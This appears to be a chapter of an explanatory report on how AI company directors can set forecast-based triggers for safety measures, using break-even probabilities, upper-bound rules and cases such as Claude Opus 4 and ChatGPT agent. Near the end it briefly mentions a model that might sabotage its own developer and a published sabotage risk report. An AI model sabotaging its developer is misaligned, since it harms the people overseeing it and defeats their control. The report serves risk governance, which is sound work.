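The Bank's committee has several safeguards against deference. Four of its nine members come from outside the Bank, each member votes individually, and the Bank publishes how they voted. Since November 2025, members have also had space in the minutes to explain their own views. A company could copy parts of this by hiring a technical adviser who reports to the directors instead of the chief executive, and by recording each director's reasons. The directors would need the adviser's comments before the decision, whereas Anthropic's directors normally receive staff criticisms afterwards.

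It is hard to tell how well the Bank's safeguards work. They did not prevent its large errors after the pandemic, but Taylor attributes much of the peak error to energy prices and other global factors that nobody could have known in advance. Bernanke suggests tracing each large error to its source to distinguish bad luck from groupthink. Repeated failures to correct a model or a judgement may be a sign of groupthink, but errors caused by unpredictable events are not. If the invented company's forecasts for its best methods were too low for three quarters in a row, directors would have good reason to question how staff make them.

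Bernanke also found that the Bank's staff built each forecast by making small changes to the previous one, which can hide a deeper fault. An adviser could guard against this by refitting the company's trend from the raw results once or twice a year, before seeing the trend that the company's staff fitted.

Directors can also agree on their response before they see the results. They might decide in March that if June's lead time is shorter than the mitigation time, work on safeguards will start unless a majority votes against it and records why. Executives would then have to argue for delaying the work instead of for starting it. None of the experiments described here involved company boards or tested whether such an agreement changes decisions.

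A company could test the page on two or three directors who have not discussed it. After ten minutes, staff would take the page away and ask each director how close the threshold is, how uncertain the forecast is, what would change it, and what the directors have to decide. If the answers differ widely, staff should rewrite the page before the board meets.

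## Should a company act on the upper end of a forecast?

When a forecast gives a range, directors have to decide which part of the range should trigger action. A company can settle this in advance with one of two rules. Under a central-estimate rule, it escalates when the central forecast of its models' capability reaches the capability threshold. Under an upper-bound rule, it escalates when a stated upper bound on that capability reaches the threshold. Both rules use the forecast for the day the safeguards would be ready if work on them started now.

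### A 95% bound is a 5% trigger

A one-sided 95% upper bound is a level that capability has a 95% chance of staying below. If the bound sits exactly at the threshold, the chance of reaching the threshold is 5%, and if the bound is higher, so is the chance. Acting when the 95% upper bound reaches the threshold is therefore the same as acting once the chance of crossing exceeds 5%. The central-estimate rule is a probability rule too, with a trigger of 50%. (The upper end of an ordinary 90% range is a one-sided 95% bound, because the range leaves out 5% at each end.)

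The right trigger depends on costs. Suppose that acting costs C and that, if the model does reach the threshold, having acted avoids a loss of L. At a chance p of crossing, acting pays on average when p × L is greater than C, so:

break-even probability = C / L

Suppose the invented company would spend $20 million in diverted staff and computing power to start its safeguards a quarter early, and would lose $400 million if a model crossed the threshold without them. The break-even probability is 20/400, or 5%. The central-estimate rule would be right only if the loss were $40 million, twice the cost of acting.

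The loss is much harder to estimate than the cost. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, and an unprotected model above the threshold has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to one, the expected loss is $1 billion and the break-even probability is 2%. If the chance is one in 100, the break-even probability is 0.2%. Nobody can defend either estimate of that chance, because Anthropic has said it isn't sure how help measured in an evaluation translates into real-world help. But both break-even probabilities are far below 50%, and most plausible ones will be when the precaution is cheap and the harm would be catastrophic.

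### Nine months or three?

The invented company's central estimate of its lead time is 9.4 months. Its cautious estimate, which assumes that its tests miss some ability and that the pace has doubled, is three months. The company needs six months for its safeguards, so under the upper-bound rule it starts on them today. Under the central-estimate rule it waits 3.4 months, until the central lead time has shrunk to six months.

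| Rule | If the model crosses after 9.4 months | If the model crosses after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Safeguards ready just in time | Safeguards 6.4 months late |
| Upper bound | Safeguards 3.4 months early | Safeguards 3 months late |

If the cautious forecast is right, a company following the central-estimate rule will still be waiting to act when its model crosses the threshold. One following the upper-bound rule will also be late, but a three-month halt would make up the delay.

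The three-month date comes from a scenario, so it has no probability until someone assigns one. Counting only random error, the model has about a 5% chance of crossing the threshold within six months, which is just enough to trigger the upper-bound rule. If directors think the cautious scenario has a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance of crossing within six months rises to about 24% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%).

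### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before deciding whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required these safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The threshold concerned a model's ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

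One piece of evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

Opus 4 would have passed under a rule based on the central estimate, because the ratio of the two groups' average scores was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8. But each average had a margin of 13 points either way. The one-sided upper bound on the ratio is about 4.0 if that margin is a 95% interval, and about 3.4 if it is only the spread of individual scores. Both bounds are above 2.8, and Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The trial could hardly have shown that the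 ratio was clearly above the limit, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

Other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous level, a score above 80% as a sign of it, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Claude Sonnet 4, tested at the same time, had a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial, and Anthropic kept the older safeguards for it.

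Anthropic had begun preparing one model earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was sufficiently far below the threshold, but the pace of progress suggested that its successors soon might not be. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model whatever the tests showed, so that it would have the safeguards ready and could start finding their faults. The drawbacks were modest. The new filters would wrongly block some legitimate requests and use moderately more computing power, but vetted customers could get exemptions.

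### ChatGPT agent and the later cyber cases

Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and its reasoning relied even more on a trend. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI's earlier models had already been on the cusp of High. Each recent gain might look minor by itself, but several together could move a model past the threshold.

No single result would have been enough to require the decision. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It scored higher than the other models on a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert's 42%. Its clearest gain was on ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they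 also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a practice for other developers to copy. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

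In cybersecurity, OpenAI could still rule out the High level that July. The agent performed about as well as o3, and no model could complete the simulated network attack without being given part of the solution. By February 2026, the company's models had rapidly improved their capture-the-flag scores, and it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra, and 25 days later it confirmed that the model had reached that level.

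Later evidence settled the question in only one of these cases, Astra. Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still could not say whether the risk was high or low. If nobody can check afterwards whether a precaution was needed, it can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm, so these cases don't show how often acting on the upper end is a mistake.

### Safety margins in law and engineering

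The EU's Code of Practice builds some of this caution into its rules. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, includes a precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Under the chapter, companies should extrapolate research and adoption trends when they identify risks. Before putting a model on the market, a company must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that this judgement must include a safety margin to allow for gaps in the evaluations and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

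In METR's (2025) template for helping companies follow the Code, the margin depends on how uncertain the assessment is. This works much like an upper-bound rule, since a company that knows less has to act earlier. But the Code sets no percentage, so two companies with identical results could choose very different margins.

Nuclear regulators are more exact. Under US rules, the metal cladding around a reactor's fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if the reactor loses its coolant. Operators may show this with realistic simulations, but must compare the limit with a high estimate of the temperature instead of the average. A common method is to run the simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the hottest result. The chance that all 59 runs fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so engineers can be 95% confident that the hottest run is at or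 above it.

An AI company can borrow reactor engineers' practice of comparing an upper bound with the limit, but its 95% upper bound will be much less reliable than theirs. The engineers can repeat a simulation of well-understood physics as often as they like and use experiments on cladding to find where the danger begins, whereas the company has only a handful of models to forecast from and a threshold written in words.

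### An alarm that is always on

Critics can object that a wide enough interval will always include the threshold. The table shows how far below its threshold the invented company must be before it can hold off on mitigation, assuming its scores rise 14 points a year and mitigation takes six months. Under the central-estimate rule, the distance is 7 points however wide the interval is.

| Typical error in level and slope | Distance at which the upper-bound rule triggers | How much earlier than the central-estimate rule |
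|---|---|---|
| 2 points, 3 points a year | 11.1 points | 3.5 months |
| 3 points, 5 points a year | 13.4 points | 5.5 months |
| 6 points, 10 points a year | 19.8 points | 11 months |

With the poorest measurements, the alarm starts almost a year sooner and may never stop. This is a drawback, but it also gives the company a reason to measure better. If it reduces its errors from those in the last row to those in the first, it has more than seven extra months before it must act.

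False alarms can also make directors less attentive to later warnings. If a company acts each time the chance of crossing within six months reaches 5%, no crossing will follow in that time in 19 cases out of 20. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe how a company under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put its effort into justifying the dismissal. Directors are less likely to dismiss warnings this way if they know the expected false-alarm rate from the start. On a steady trend, many of those alarms will be early rather than wrong. The invented company has only a 5% chance of crossing within six months but a 43% chance within nine, and it will need the safeguards either way.

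A halt is different, because a company can't recover the sales it loses to a rival in the meantime. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, less responsible ones will take the lead.

A company that wants to avoid the trigger can narrow its intervals, sometimes through a choice that looks technical, such as which sources of variation to count. OpenAI disclosed that the 95% intervals in its ChatGPT agent system card capture variation between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems, and so can be too narrow. In the earlier example of a test with 35 tasks, ten runs of each and an average score of 50%, counting only the variation between runs gives a one-sided upper bound of 54%. Counting the choice of tasks as well gives 59%. If the company has to act when the upper bound reaches 55%, it must act under the second calculation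 but not the first.

### Cheap responses first

Most of these objections are weaker if the company has several responses with different triggers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards and responses apply at each level. The company can use the break-even formula to set the triggers. In the table, the invented company assumes that harder tests would give it enough warning in half the cases.

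| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the model crosses | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest the newest model on harder tasks | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Start the safeguards a quarter early | $20 million | $400 million | 5% |
| Halt a release until the safeguards are ready | $120 million | $400 million | 30% |

If the estimated chance of crossing the capability threshold were 24%, the company would pay for the tests and start on the safeguards but not yet halt the release. It would halt the release if the new tests raised the estimate above 30%.

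The EU Code already has a graded element, since it expects companies to run light evaluations throughout a model's life and deeper ones when the results justify them. Anthropic responded similarly to uncertainty about automated research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this capability, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

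Bova and colleagues' formal model shows how much extra testing can achieve. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that testers report the highest level they manage to detect, which may be lower than the true one. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, then:

chance of understating the true level by more than d = e^(−kd)

A safety buffer must therefore be about 3/k levels wide to cover the shortfall 95% of the time, where k is the sensitivity of the testing. That is 1.5 levels at a sensitivity of 2 and six levels at a sensitivity of 0.5. An upper-bound rule is more burdensome when testing is weak, because the company has to act while its measured results are still far from the threshold.

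In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, danger rises by one level per time step and the threshold is halfway up a ten-level scale. The more sensitive of two sets of tests detects the crossing after half a step on average. The other set, which is a quarter as sensitive, takes 1.5 steps and has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. That chance rises to 40% if testers write few tests for levels more than one step above the threshold. If the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier, which reveal the trend, and harder tests, which limit the delay in noticing a crossing. It leaves out false positives, and Bova and colleagues found it difficult to estimate the sensitivity of real evaluations, so the numbers are only illustrative.

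Outside review is the best protection against a company choosing a forecast interval that suits it. The company could commit to a statistical method before testing, then give the raw results to a reviewer who independently calculates the upper bound before executives decide. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. GovAI objects that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

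### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic followed something close to an upper-bound rule for almost two and a half years, then gave up the most demanding part of it. Its original policy implied that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

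Anthropic said its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Acting as a precaution had worked inside the company, but it gave Anthropic a weak case for persuading governments and rivals to act too, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company also could not achieve the strictest security Anthropic might need, which was protection against the most capable state attackers.

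Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly by arguing that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause, so staff were under pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure. He also expects a long period in which a company can't show that the risk is low and no one can yet show that it is high. A company that paused alone during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable.

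The break-even formula helps explain why the rule survived in one case but not the other. The Opus 4 safeguards wrongly blocked some requests and used some computing power, so a small chance of danger justified them. A pause that might last years would have far greater drawbacks. It would also avoid less harm from misuse if criminals could turn to a rival's model. Both differences raise the break-even probability, perhaps above any level that ambiguous tests could support. This argument is weaker for a model that might sabotage its own developer, because a pause would prevent that harm whatever rivals did.

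GovAI's researchers reacted negatively at first. They think that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They later became more positive, because the old policy already had an escape clause and they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases gives Karnofsky's side some support, since no binding commitment forced it, but the executives who made that decision can also reverse it.

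GovAI suggests a less burdensome commitment, requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. A forecast's upper bound would be a suitable trigger for that approval. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary board meeting, and executives would have less reason to argue that the model was just below the threshold.
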